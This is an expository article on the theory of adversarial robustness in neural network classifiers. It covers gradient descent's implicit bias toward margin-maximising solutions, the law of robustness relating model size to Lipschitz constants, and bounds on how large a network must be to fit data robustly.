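# Can gradient descent find robust neural networks when they exist?

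## Robust networks, gradient descent and the gap between existing and being found

A neural network classifier uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a label to an input such as an image. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, usually chosen by gradient descent, until the network labels a collection of known examples correctly. The resulting networks often label new examples well too. But an attacker can usually take an image that a network labels correctly and find a change, too small for a person to notice, that makes the label wrong.

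Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this weakness in deep networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. One of their networks, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, made no mistakes on its training images and mislabelled only 1.64% of the test images. Yet changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The harmful changes are therefore rare among changes of their size, but an optimisation procedure finds them.

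For many datasets, theorists can write down a network of the same type as the trained one that labels every training example correctly and withstands far larger changes to the input. The trained network's fragility on these datasets is therefore not inherent to neural networks. Vardi (2022) writes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that it is unclear why gradient methods tend to learn fragile networks even when robust ones exist.

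### Measuring robustness

An input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The network computes a number $f(x)$, and its sign is the predicted label. An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that an attacker chooses so that the network misclassifies $x+\delta$. Most of the theory here measures size with the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$, while experiments on images often use $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single coordinate. A result for one norm does not automatically hold for the other.

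The robust radius of a network at an input it labels correctly is the distance from that input to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. No perturbation smaller than this can change the answer. The smallest robust radius over the training set is the input margin, which Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) call the robustness margin in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*.

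To score a classifier over a whole population of inputs, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, use a loss that equals 1 if any allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. In the notation above it is

$$\ell_\varepsilon(f,x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }\operatorname{sign}f(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

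Robust accuracy is one minus the average of this loss. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives ordinary accuracy, also called clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because the failure of one attack does not prove that all attacks would fail.

A robust radius also has to be judged against the size of the inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, place all inputs on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so that a typical coordinate has size about 1. No two inputs are more than $2\sqrt d$ apart, so if both labels occur, no network can have a robust radius of larger order than $\sqrt d$ at every example. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55. They consider a network robust if its radius grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, the best possible order, and non-robust if perturbations of some smaller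 order can change its predicted labels.

### The network and its training

Much of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network

$$f(\theta;x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x+b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}.$$

Each of the $k$ terms is a neuron, and $k$ is the width. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, adds a bias $b_j$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore splits the input space into a half where it is active and a half where it contributes nothing. The vector $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases.

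For a training example $(x_i,y_i)$, the product $q_i(\theta)=y_i f(\theta;x_i)$ is positive exactly when the network is right, and a larger value means a more confident answer. Training minimises the sum $\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i \ell(q_i(\theta))$. Two choices of $\ell$ dominate the theory: the exponential loss $e^{-q}$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-q})$. Both fall towards zero as $q$ grows and never reach it. Gradient descent repeats the update

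$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)$$

with a step size $\eta$. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which $\theta$ follows a continuous curve with $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$. (Where a ReLU has a kink and no gradient exists, theorists use a generalised gradient, built from averages of the gradients nearby.) The curve is easier to analyse than the jumps, so many theorems cover gradient flow only.

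A network interpolates when it fits every training example correctly. Modern networks have so many weights that infinitely many settings of them interpolate the same data (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025, *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*). Standard training, meaning gradient descent on the loss above, evaluates the network only at the training examples. Two networks with the same outputs on those examples therefore have the same loss, even if one network's decision boundary is much closer to the examples.

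### Three questions and four explanations

A trained network may be fragile because no robust network exists, because the training data don't contain enough information to identify one, or because gradient descent doesn't find it. Bubeck and colleagues have terms for the first two matters, neither of which involves gradient descent. They call a task "robustly feasible" if a robust classifier exists, and "robustly learnable" from $n$ examples if some algorithm, with no limit on its running time, can usually produce one from a sample of that size.

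Bubeck and colleagues then list four mutually exclusive explanations for why all known classification algorithms are vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding the classifier is computationally intractable.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" cites people, who label images with few errors and are hard to fool, as evidence that robust classifiers exist. It also constructs a classification task and proves that learning a robust classifier for it is intractable for a broad class of algorithms.

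Suppose that a robust network exists, the training set suffices to identify it, and some fast procedure would return it, but gradient descent returns a fragile network instead. On the list, this counts as not yet having the right algorithm. But the claim here is much more specific: the algorithm is gradient descent, and the failure is due to which of the many interpolating networks it selects. Supporting this claim requires ruling out the other three explanations for the same data. The cleanest way is to give an explicit formula for a robust network in terms of the training examples, which shows both that the network exists and that it is easy to compute.

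The list concerns classifiers of any kind, so "no robust classifier exists" is a far stronger statement than "no robust network of this width exists". A network can fail for lack of width on a task where a wider one would succeed. The list also concerns robustness over the whole population of inputs, whereas most theorems about gradient descent concern the input margin, which involves only the training examples. Vardi and colleagues argue that this focus on the training examples makes their negative result more significant, since robustness around those examples ought to be easier to achieve. But an explicit network that is robust on the training set may still do badly on new inputs. It settles the question about optimisation on that dataset but doesn't show whether the data are enough to determine a classifier that is robust in general.

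### Where gradient flow goes after it fits the data

The best general description of which interpolating network gradient descent selects applies to homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$. The two-layer network above has $L=2$, since $\alpha$ enters once through each layer. Deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and no biases beyond the first layer.

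Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network does not change the labels it predicts, but once every $q_i$ is positive, it increases every $q_i$ and so reduces every loss term. No finite weights therefore minimize the loss, and the weights grow for as long as training continues. Classification and robustness depend only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, worked out what happens to that direction. Suppose that at some moment the total loss is below $\ell(0)$, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln 2$ for the logistic loss. No single term can then exceed $\ell(0)$, so every $q_i$ is positive and the network interpolates. From that moment on, under gradient flow, the loss tends to zero, the weights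 grow without bound, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta;x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are given below. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the network is homogeneous, this is equivalent to maximising the parameter margin $\min_i q_i(\theta)/\|\theta\|^L$, which is the network's lowest confidence on any example relative to the size of the weights.

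Although this problem is not written into the loss, it arises because the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient as the weights grow. Take two examples with margins 10 and 12 under the exponential loss. The first contributes about seven times as much to the loss as the second. If the outputs are scaled up tenfold, the margins become 100 and 120, and the ratio becomes nearly 500 million. Lyu and Li formalized this using the quantity $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^L$, a smoothed version of the parameter margin for the exponential loss. They proved that it never decreases once the loss is below the threshold. Since it is also bounded above, it must level off. A further inequality relates its growth to the change in the direction of the weights, so there must be times when the direction is almost constant and the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.

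That argument covers the limit of any subsequence of directions, but the direction itself may not converge. Lyu and Li built a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for functions composed of the usual layers by proving that the direction's path has finite length.

A vector $\theta$ is a KKT point if there are numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ for which four conditions hold:

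$$\theta=\sum_{i}\lambda_i y_i\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i),\qquad y_i f(\theta;x_i)\ge 1,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ if }\ y_i f(\theta;x_i)>1.$$

The equation on the left, stationarity, means that shrinking the weights would lower the objective but, to first order, would also push some example below its required margin. Feasibility restates the constraint that every margin be at least 1. The condition $\lambda_i\ge0$ means that a constraint can only push an example's margin up. The last condition, complementary slackness, removes every example whose margin exceeds 1 from the sum, so only examples with a margin of exactly 1 contribute to the solution.

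For the two-layer network, stationarity takes a concrete form for each neuron:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i,$$

where $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$, 0 if it is inactive, and something between if the example lies exactly on the neuron's threshold. Every neuron's weight vector is thus a combination of training inputs. This gives an attacker who knows the training data a good idea of which directions the network responds to.

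A point can satisfy the KKT conditions without solving the problem. Vardi compares reaching such a point to reaching a point of zero gradient in unconstrained optimization, which may not be a minimum. A KKT point is always the global optimum for linear classifiers, but for deeper networks it may not even be a local optimum.

The theorem also describes a limit, which training approaches slowly. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data with a constant step size, and its parameter margin reached about 0.00018 and was still rising slowly. Increasing the step size as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes. An ordinary training run may well stop far short of the limit, although the weights approximately satisfy the KKT conditions after a finite time.

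Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. Lyu and Li's result for gradient descent with discrete steps assumes a smooth network, which rules out ReLU. Schechtman and Schreuder extended the conclusion to constant-step stochastic gradient descent on ReLU networks, provided that the parameter margin stays above some positive value late in training. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended it to a class of nearly homogeneous networks, including some with skip connections. Changing the optimiser affects the conclusion more. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that these two popular alternatives to gradient descent also tend towards KKT points, but of problems that replace $\|\theta\|_2$ with a different norm. For Adam, the norm is the size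 of the largest single weight, and for Muon it is built from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Their proofs assume that the network is smooth and that the direction of the parameters converges.

### Parameter margin and input margin

For a linear classifier $f(x)=w^\top x$, a large parameter margin and a large robust radius are the same thing. The Euclidean distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_2$. If the least confident example has margin 1, the robust radius is $1/\|w\|_2$, so the weights with the smallest norm give the largest radius.

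Suppose the training set has three examples in the plane, $(2,1)$ and $(5,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2,1)$ with label $-1$. The weights $w=(1,1)$ classify all three correctly, with margins 3, 5 and 1. Their norm is $\sqrt2$, and the closest example is about 0.71 from the boundary. The weights $w=(\tfrac12,0)$ give margins 1, 2.5 and 1. Their norm is $\tfrac12$, and the closest examples are 2 from the boundary. These weights are also the KKT point, with $\lambda=\tfrac18$ for the two examples on the margin and $\lambda=0$ for $(5,0)$, which could move further from the boundary without changing the solution.

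Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had already proved that gradient descent with the logistic loss converges in direction to this maximum-margin solution whenever a linear classifier can separate the data. Standard training therefore finds the most robust linear classifier, though very slowly, without any adversarial examples in the training set. This holds when the size of the attacker's change is measured in the Euclidean norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) relates maximum robustness to minimum weight norm through dual norms, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ calls for weights with a small sum of absolute values instead of a small Euclidean norm.

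With ReLU neurons, the identity weakens to an inequality. If the output changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the input, an example with margin $q$ has a robust radius of at least $q/K$. Lyu and Li used a bound of this type to suggest that longer training might improve robustness. But this is only a lower bound, and networks with a larger parameter margin can have a smaller robust radius.

Vardi and colleagues give an example that is easy to check by hand. In 100 dimensions, let example $i$ have its $i$-th coordinate equal to 10 and all others zero, with label $+1$ for the first 50 examples and $-1$ for the rest. Write $u_j$ for the $j$-th coordinate of an input, and compare

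$$A(u)=\sum_j y_j\,\sigma(0.2\,u_j-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad B(u)=\sum_j y_j\,\sigma(0.1\,u_j).$$

Both networks give every example a margin of exactly 1. Network $B$ has no biases and smaller weights, with a squared weight norm of 101 against 204 for $A$, so it has the larger parameter margin. In $A$, the bias keeps each neuron switched off until its own coordinate reaches 5, and no perturbation shorter than 5 can flip any label. In $B$, the neurons belonging to the other examples sit exactly at their thresholds. Raising each of the 50 negative coordinates of a positive example by 0.4 switches on 50 neurons together, and the output drops from $1$ to $-1$. The whole perturbation has length 2.8, and half of it already brings the output to zero. In 10,000 dimensions, the same construction gives a version of $A$ whose labels no perturbation shorter than 50 can flip, while a perturbation of length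 2.8 can still flip a label in $B$.

The biases that protect $A$ add to its weight norm, so the margin problem penalises them, and its objective includes no term for the protection they provide. This example only shows that the two margins can rank a pair of networks in opposite orders, and training might still end at neither network. Vardi and colleagues went further and proved that every KKT point is non-robust when the dataset is nearly orthogonal and small relative to the dimension.

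## Do robust networks exist, and how large must they be?

### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, an attacker who can move each by $\varepsilon$ can bring them to the same point, and no classifier can be right about both. So whether a robust classifier exists depends first on the distance between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured that distance in MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes from ImageNet). For each image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference at any single coordinate, with coordinate values running from 0 to 1.

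| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the perturbation size that researchers usually allow. The ratio is smallest for SVHN, at about three, and is nearly seven for CIFAR-10. In measuring these distances, Yang and colleagues excluded three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, two of which were the same picture with different labels, and a few duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

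They then proved that separation is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let the classifier assign each input to the class that contains the nearest possible input. If an attacker moves a possible input by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The classifier therefore makes no mistakes and has a robust radius of at least $r$ at every possible input. A separation of 0.212 gives $r=0.106$, over three times the usual perturbation for CIFAR-10.

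Yang and colleagues used this result to argue against the claim that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had supported that claim with an artificial distribution on which every accurate classifier is fragile. But the classes in that distribution overlap, because its Gaussian coordinates have unlimited range. Tsipras and colleagues' result also needs perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class averages.

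The proof requires the classes to be separated across every image that could occur, including every possible cat picture, but the measurements cover only finite collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that near-identical images from different classes must be rare because none turned up in the test sets. However, when they assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random as a control, the closest pair of differently labelled training images was still 0.125 apart, four times the perturbation size. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. Most of the separation in CIFAR-10 therefore comes from images being far apart regardless of what they show. A distance-based classifier would be robust around the training images even if the labels were meaningless, so its existence is weak evidence that anyone could learn a robust classifier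 for new images.

### Robust on the training images, fragile on new ones

The same researchers trained networks in several ways and compared accuracy on training and test images. Three methods gave the most robust networks. Adversarial training runs gradient descent on examples that an attack has perturbed during training. Their version of robust self-training adds the ordinary loss to the adversarial loss. TRADES adds a penalty when the network's output on a perturbed image differs from its output on the original.

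On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%, and TRADES at its strongest setting gave 84.5% and 48.6%. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of the training images correctly under attack, 50 points higher than on the test images. Yang and colleagues also estimated how steeply each network's output changes near the test images, and got 426 for the standard network and between 13 and 28 for the networks from the three robust methods. The robust methods make networks smoother, but much of the robustness they produce does not carry over to new images.

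Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. For TRADES on SVHN, the gap shrank from 24 points to 6, mostly because training accuracy under attack fell from about 82% to 69%. Test accuracy under attack rose from 58.1% to 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% for TRADES and left it at about 43% for adversarial training. All of these figures come from single training runs and a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack usually lowered them by 1 to 5 points.

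Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the data. Their results are also consistent with at least two other explanations. The training set may be too small to determine a robust classifier, a possibility studied in a separate literature on sample sizes. Alternatively, the networks may be too small to represent such a classifier.

### The law of robustness

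Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, turned the second reading into a precise conjecture. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $K$, the most that a network's output can change per unit change in its input. Their data are deliberately patternless: $n$ inputs drawn at random from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, with labels decided by coin flips. They conjectured that any two-layer network with $k$ neurons that fits such data has

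$$K\ \ge\ c\sqrt{n/k}$$

for some fixed constant $c$. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit the labels, and the conjecture then gives a $K$ of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping $K$ constant as the dimension grows would take about $n$ neurons, one for each example.

With one neuron per example, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}10\,y_i\,\sigma(x_i^\top x-0.9).$$

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so neuron $i$ is active only near its own example, and at that example it outputs exactly $y_i$. No two neurons are active at the same point on the sphere, and $K$ is at most 10. The thresholds serve the same purpose as the biases in network $A$ of the previous section. The conjecture is essentially that no network with far fewer neurons can be comparably smooth.

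Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also trained networks of both sizes with the Adam optimiser. As $d$ grew, the largest gradient they found at randomly drawn points stayed roughly constant with $n$ neurons but grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ with $10n/d$ neurons. This is a loose check on $K$, because random points can miss the steepest places, but the results do match the predicted pattern for a standard optimiser on random data.

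Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version, which covers deep networks and almost any other model with $p$ adjustable parameters. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the label that remains once the input is known, averaged over inputs. No function of the input can predict this part, so it is called the noise level. If a model's mean squared error on the training set is at most $\nu-\gamma$, then with high probability

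$$K\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\nu}}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. A two-layer network of width $k$ has about $kd$ parameters, which turns $\sqrt{nd/p}$ into the $\sqrt{n/k}$ of the conjecture.

The theorem requires the weights to be at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$, and the inputs to come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry or a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and spheres have this property.

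The proof works by counting functions. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant $K$ is chosen before the data is drawn, and the labels are coin flips. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be near $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and near $-1$ on another. For at least one of these two values, the probability that the function is near it is at most about $e^{-d/K^2}$. About half of the $n$ examples need that value, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. A model with $p$ bounded parameters can produce roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{p-nd/K^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least of order $nd/K^2$, which rearranges to give the law.

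The rate cannot improve in general, as an example from Bubeck and Sellke shows. Their function has a smooth bump of height $y_i$ at each example, takes $n(d+1)$ numbers to describe, and has a constant $K$.

### A worked example

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. If a model perfectly fitted coin-flip labels on these images, the law would give a $K$ of order $\sqrt{100}=10$ with 470,000 parameters and of order 1 with 47 million. For labels of $\pm1$ and inputs of length about 1, the bound $q/K$ can then guarantee a robust radius of 0.1 for the smaller model and 1 for the larger at an example with margin $q=1$. These estimates leave out constants, so the tenfold ratio is more meaningful than either value.

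Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke put the effective dimension of MNIST between 15 and 150, which lowers the required size to between 1 and 10 million parameters. They compare this with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks are too small.

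This estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which alone changes it by a factor of ten, and on the isoperimetry assumption, which accounts for the whole factor of $d$. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and obtained $K\gtrsim\gamma\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution of inputs of bounded size. Their bound allows for the possibility that about $n$ parameters are enough. They point out that models with about a million parameters fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images robustly, and that 10 to 100 million are enough for ImageNet's roughly 10 million images.

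Wu and colleagues also proved that $K$ is at least of order $\gamma n^{1/d}$, however large the model is. This bound matters only when the number of examples $n$ is exponential in the dimension $d$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004.

### Arbitrary weights and other kinds of data

The limit on the size of the weights in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is more than a convenience. They constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law. For two layers, the original conjecture allowed weights of any size, and that case stayed open until July 2026. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, then proved it for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation, up to one logarithm. For a ReLU network of width $k$, the bound is

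$$K\ \ge\ c\,\gamma\sqrt{\frac{n}{(k+1)\,\log\!\big(C(k+1)nd/\gamma\big)}}.$$

The earlier way of counting fails when weights are unbounded, because a grid over all possible weights would have infinitely many points. Shmalo instead counts the functions themselves. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a hyperplane, where the slope changes abruptly. No other crease passes through a typical point on that crease, so no other neuron can cancel the change there. If the function's slope never exceeds $K$, it can change by at most $2K$ at a crease, however large the weights are. A finite grid of creases within this bound therefore covers all the functions that matter. Smooth activations produce no creases, and the conjecture remains open for them except in some special cases, such as very narrow networks.

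A second version of Shmalo's theorem uses the number of distinct creases instead of the number of neurons, as long as there are no more creases than examples. A network with a million neurons whose creases lie on only a thousand hyperplanes has the same bound as a network with a thousand neurons. Extra width therefore relaxes the bound only if training gives the neurons different creases. Shmalo also constructed a ReLU network with $2n$ neurons that fits any labels with $K$ below 5 when the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the law is accurate to within a logarithmic factor at that width.

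Peter (2026) relaxed four of the assumptions in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*. The law keeps its $\sqrt{nd/p}$ rate for inputs that concentrate less sharply than a Gaussian, given enough examples relative to the model's size. For inputs drawn from a mixture, the bound depends on the average concentration of the components, whereas the earlier theorem used the worst one. The law also holds for models with several outputs, such as multiclass classifiers, though in the Euclidean norm the bound can be weaker by a factor of the square root of the number of outputs. The examples may come from a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before, instead of being drawn independently. All four extensions still require label noise.

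### Noise, slopes and decision boundaries

The bound does not apply without noise. Suppose that the first coordinate is at least 0.5 for every input with label $+1$ and at most $-0.5$ for every input with label $-1$. The function $f(x)=2x_1$ then classifies every input correctly with a margin of at least 1. It has one non-zero weight and $K=2$, however many examples there are. Small robust networks also exist for data that fall into well-separated clusters. Bubeck and Sellke say they need noise because otherwise the model's functions might include a smooth, perfect classifier. They believe that some law may hold for clean labels too, but that proving it would require analysing how learning algorithms behave, as well as what a model can represent.

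Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of $\pm1$ labels were flipped at random, $\nu$ would be about 0.13. A model that fitted every label, including the flipped ones, would then need about $0.13\,nd$ parameters to keep $K$ near 1. This is still a large number, but it is needed only because the model fits the mistakes. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

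Fitting the mistakes smoothly also helps little on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network's training error is $\hat R$, its robust error on new inputs exceeds its robust training error by at least $\nu-(\sqrt{\hat R}+K\varepsilon)^2$, where $\nu$ is the noise level. When $K$ is small and the fit is perfect, this bound is close to $\nu$. The network then looks robust on the training set, but its error on new inputs still cannot fall below the noise level.

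The Lipschitz constant is also an indirect measure of robustness. Take two examples on a line, at $-1$ with label $-1$ and at $1$ with label $+1$, and let $f(x)=100x$, clipped to stay between $-1$ and $1$. Its steepest slope is 100, but its decision boundary is at 0, halfway between the examples, so no classifier can tolerate larger perturbations of both. A steep slope far from the data doesn't make a classifier less robust, so a large $K$ removes one guarantee of robustness without showing that any attack succeeds.

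A version of the law for classifiers avoids this problem. Peter describes a result by von Berg and colleagues (2026) that bounds the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary. For a classifier that fits $n$ examples and comes from a class of $e^p$ functions, with $p\ge n$, this distance is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt d)$. The distance therefore shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows unless $p$ is at least of order $n\sqrt d$, which is less than $nd$ but much more than $n$.

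All of these results give sizes below which smoothness or robustness is impossible, but a larger model may still be fragile. For example, Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied models that keep a first layer of random neurons fixed and train only the layer after it. By their measure, these models are not robust no matter how many parameters they have.

### Memorising a training set robustly

A separate group of theorems is about how large a network must be to fit a given training set with a given input margin. They don't require noise or a data distribution, and concern the robust radius directly.

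*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) considers any $n$ points in the $d$-dimensional unit ball whose two classes are at least $2r$ apart. It proves that some ReLU network with about $nd$ non-zero weights, up to logarithmic factors, classifies every point correctly under every perturbation smaller than $r/2$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The paper also shows that some datasets need at least order $\sqrt{nd}$ weights, and $\sqrt{nd}$ is only about 12,000 for the same $n$ and $d$.

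Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, narrowed this range by tracking how the cost depends on the required radius. Let $\rho$ be the required robust radius divided by half the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled examples. When $\rho$ is near 1, the regions the network must protect almost touch. Ignoring logarithms, and with distances in the Euclidean norm, they found three regimes:

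- For $\rho$ up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, about $\sqrt n$ parameters are enough, which is also what a network needs to fit the examples with no robustness at all.
- From there up to $1/(5\sqrt d)$, about $n d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ parameters are enough, if the network may make an arbitrarily small error.
- Above that, about $n d^2\rho^4$ parameters are enough.

They also constructed a dataset on which every robust network needs a first layer of at least $\rho^2\min(n-1,d)$ neurons.

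The free regime is of little practical use. For the $n$ and $d$ of CIFAR-10, it ends at a perturbation-to-separation ratio of about $0.00000007$, whereas the usual perturbation and the measured separation give $0.031/0.106$, or about 0.29. Yang and colleagues measured these in the largest-coordinate norm, so the comparison is rough. At 0.29, the lower bound requires about 260 neurons in the first layer, and so roughly 800,000 parameters, while the upper bound is about 3.5 billion. The number of parameters needed is therefore uncertain by a factor of several thousand. These bounds also count weights equal to zero, which Li and colleagues leave out, so the two sets of bounds are not directly comparable.

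### Exponentially large networks for new inputs

Robustness on inputs outside the training set can require far more parameters. Li and colleagues constructed pairs of linearly separable classes in $d$ dimensions that lie at least $2r$ apart. On these classes, every network with fewer than about $(1/2r)^{(d-1)/6}$ parameters has a robust error above some fixed positive constant. For the dimension and separation of CIFAR-10, that formula gives a number with more than 300 digits.

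The construction places about $(1/2r)^{d-1}$ points on a grid, with spacing $2r$ in the first $d-1$ coordinates and the last coordinate set to $\tfrac12$. It labels the points arbitrarily, then moves each point labelled $+1$ up by a tiny amount in the last coordinate and each point labelled $-1$ down by the same amount. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors. But an attacker can erase so small a difference, so a robust classifier has to reproduce the arbitrary labels from the other coordinates. A network's number of parameters limits how many labellings it can produce, and covering every labelling of this exponentially large grid takes exponentially many parameters.

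The theorem concerns the worst case. The only simple rule in the data uses a coordinate that the attacker controls completely, and the other coordinates determine the label only through a lookup table. A shortage of data would also be a problem here, because once the attacker has erased the last coordinate, there is no way to know the label of a grid point that never appeared in training. Still, the theorem shows that separation between classes, even together with a simple rule for clean inputs, doesn't guarantee that a network of reasonable size can be robust. The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues always exists for separated classes, but a network may need to be enormous to match it.

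Natural images are probably more structured than this. Li and colleagues also considered data on a curved surface, or manifold, of dimension $m$ much smaller than $d$. For such data, a network of size exponential in about $m\log d$, instead of $d$, is sufficient. But their definition of robustness only covers perturbed inputs that stay on the surface, and an attacker who changes pixels freely can leave it.

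They proved a similar lower bound on the number of parameters, of order $(2r\sqrt{d/m})^{-m/2}$, and concluded that exponential growth in $m$ is unavoidable. The bound grows exponentially only when $2r\sqrt{d/m}$ is below 1. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, a separation of 0.737 and the roughly 10 dimensions that Li and colleagues cite, that quantity is about 6.5, so the bound is far below one parameter and rules out no network.

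Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new inputs because of limits on what networks can express, rather than limits of current algorithms. Yang and colleagues disagree and attribute the drop to training methods. Neither group settles the question for images, because Li and colleagues argue from worst-case constructions and Yang and colleagues from finite datasets.

### Network size and standard training on CIFAR-10

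Yang and colleagues ran one experiment that separates size from training. They robustly trained standard architectures on the training and test images together, to test only whether networks of that size can be robust on all of the images. Accuracy under attack on the test set reached 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples.

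The CIFAR-10 network had 40 layers, and the comparison of training methods used the same architecture. In that comparison, standard training fitted every training image, but the attack fooled the resulting network on all of them. A network with this architecture can resist the same attack on nearly every image, so lack of size can't explain why standard training didn't find a robust one.

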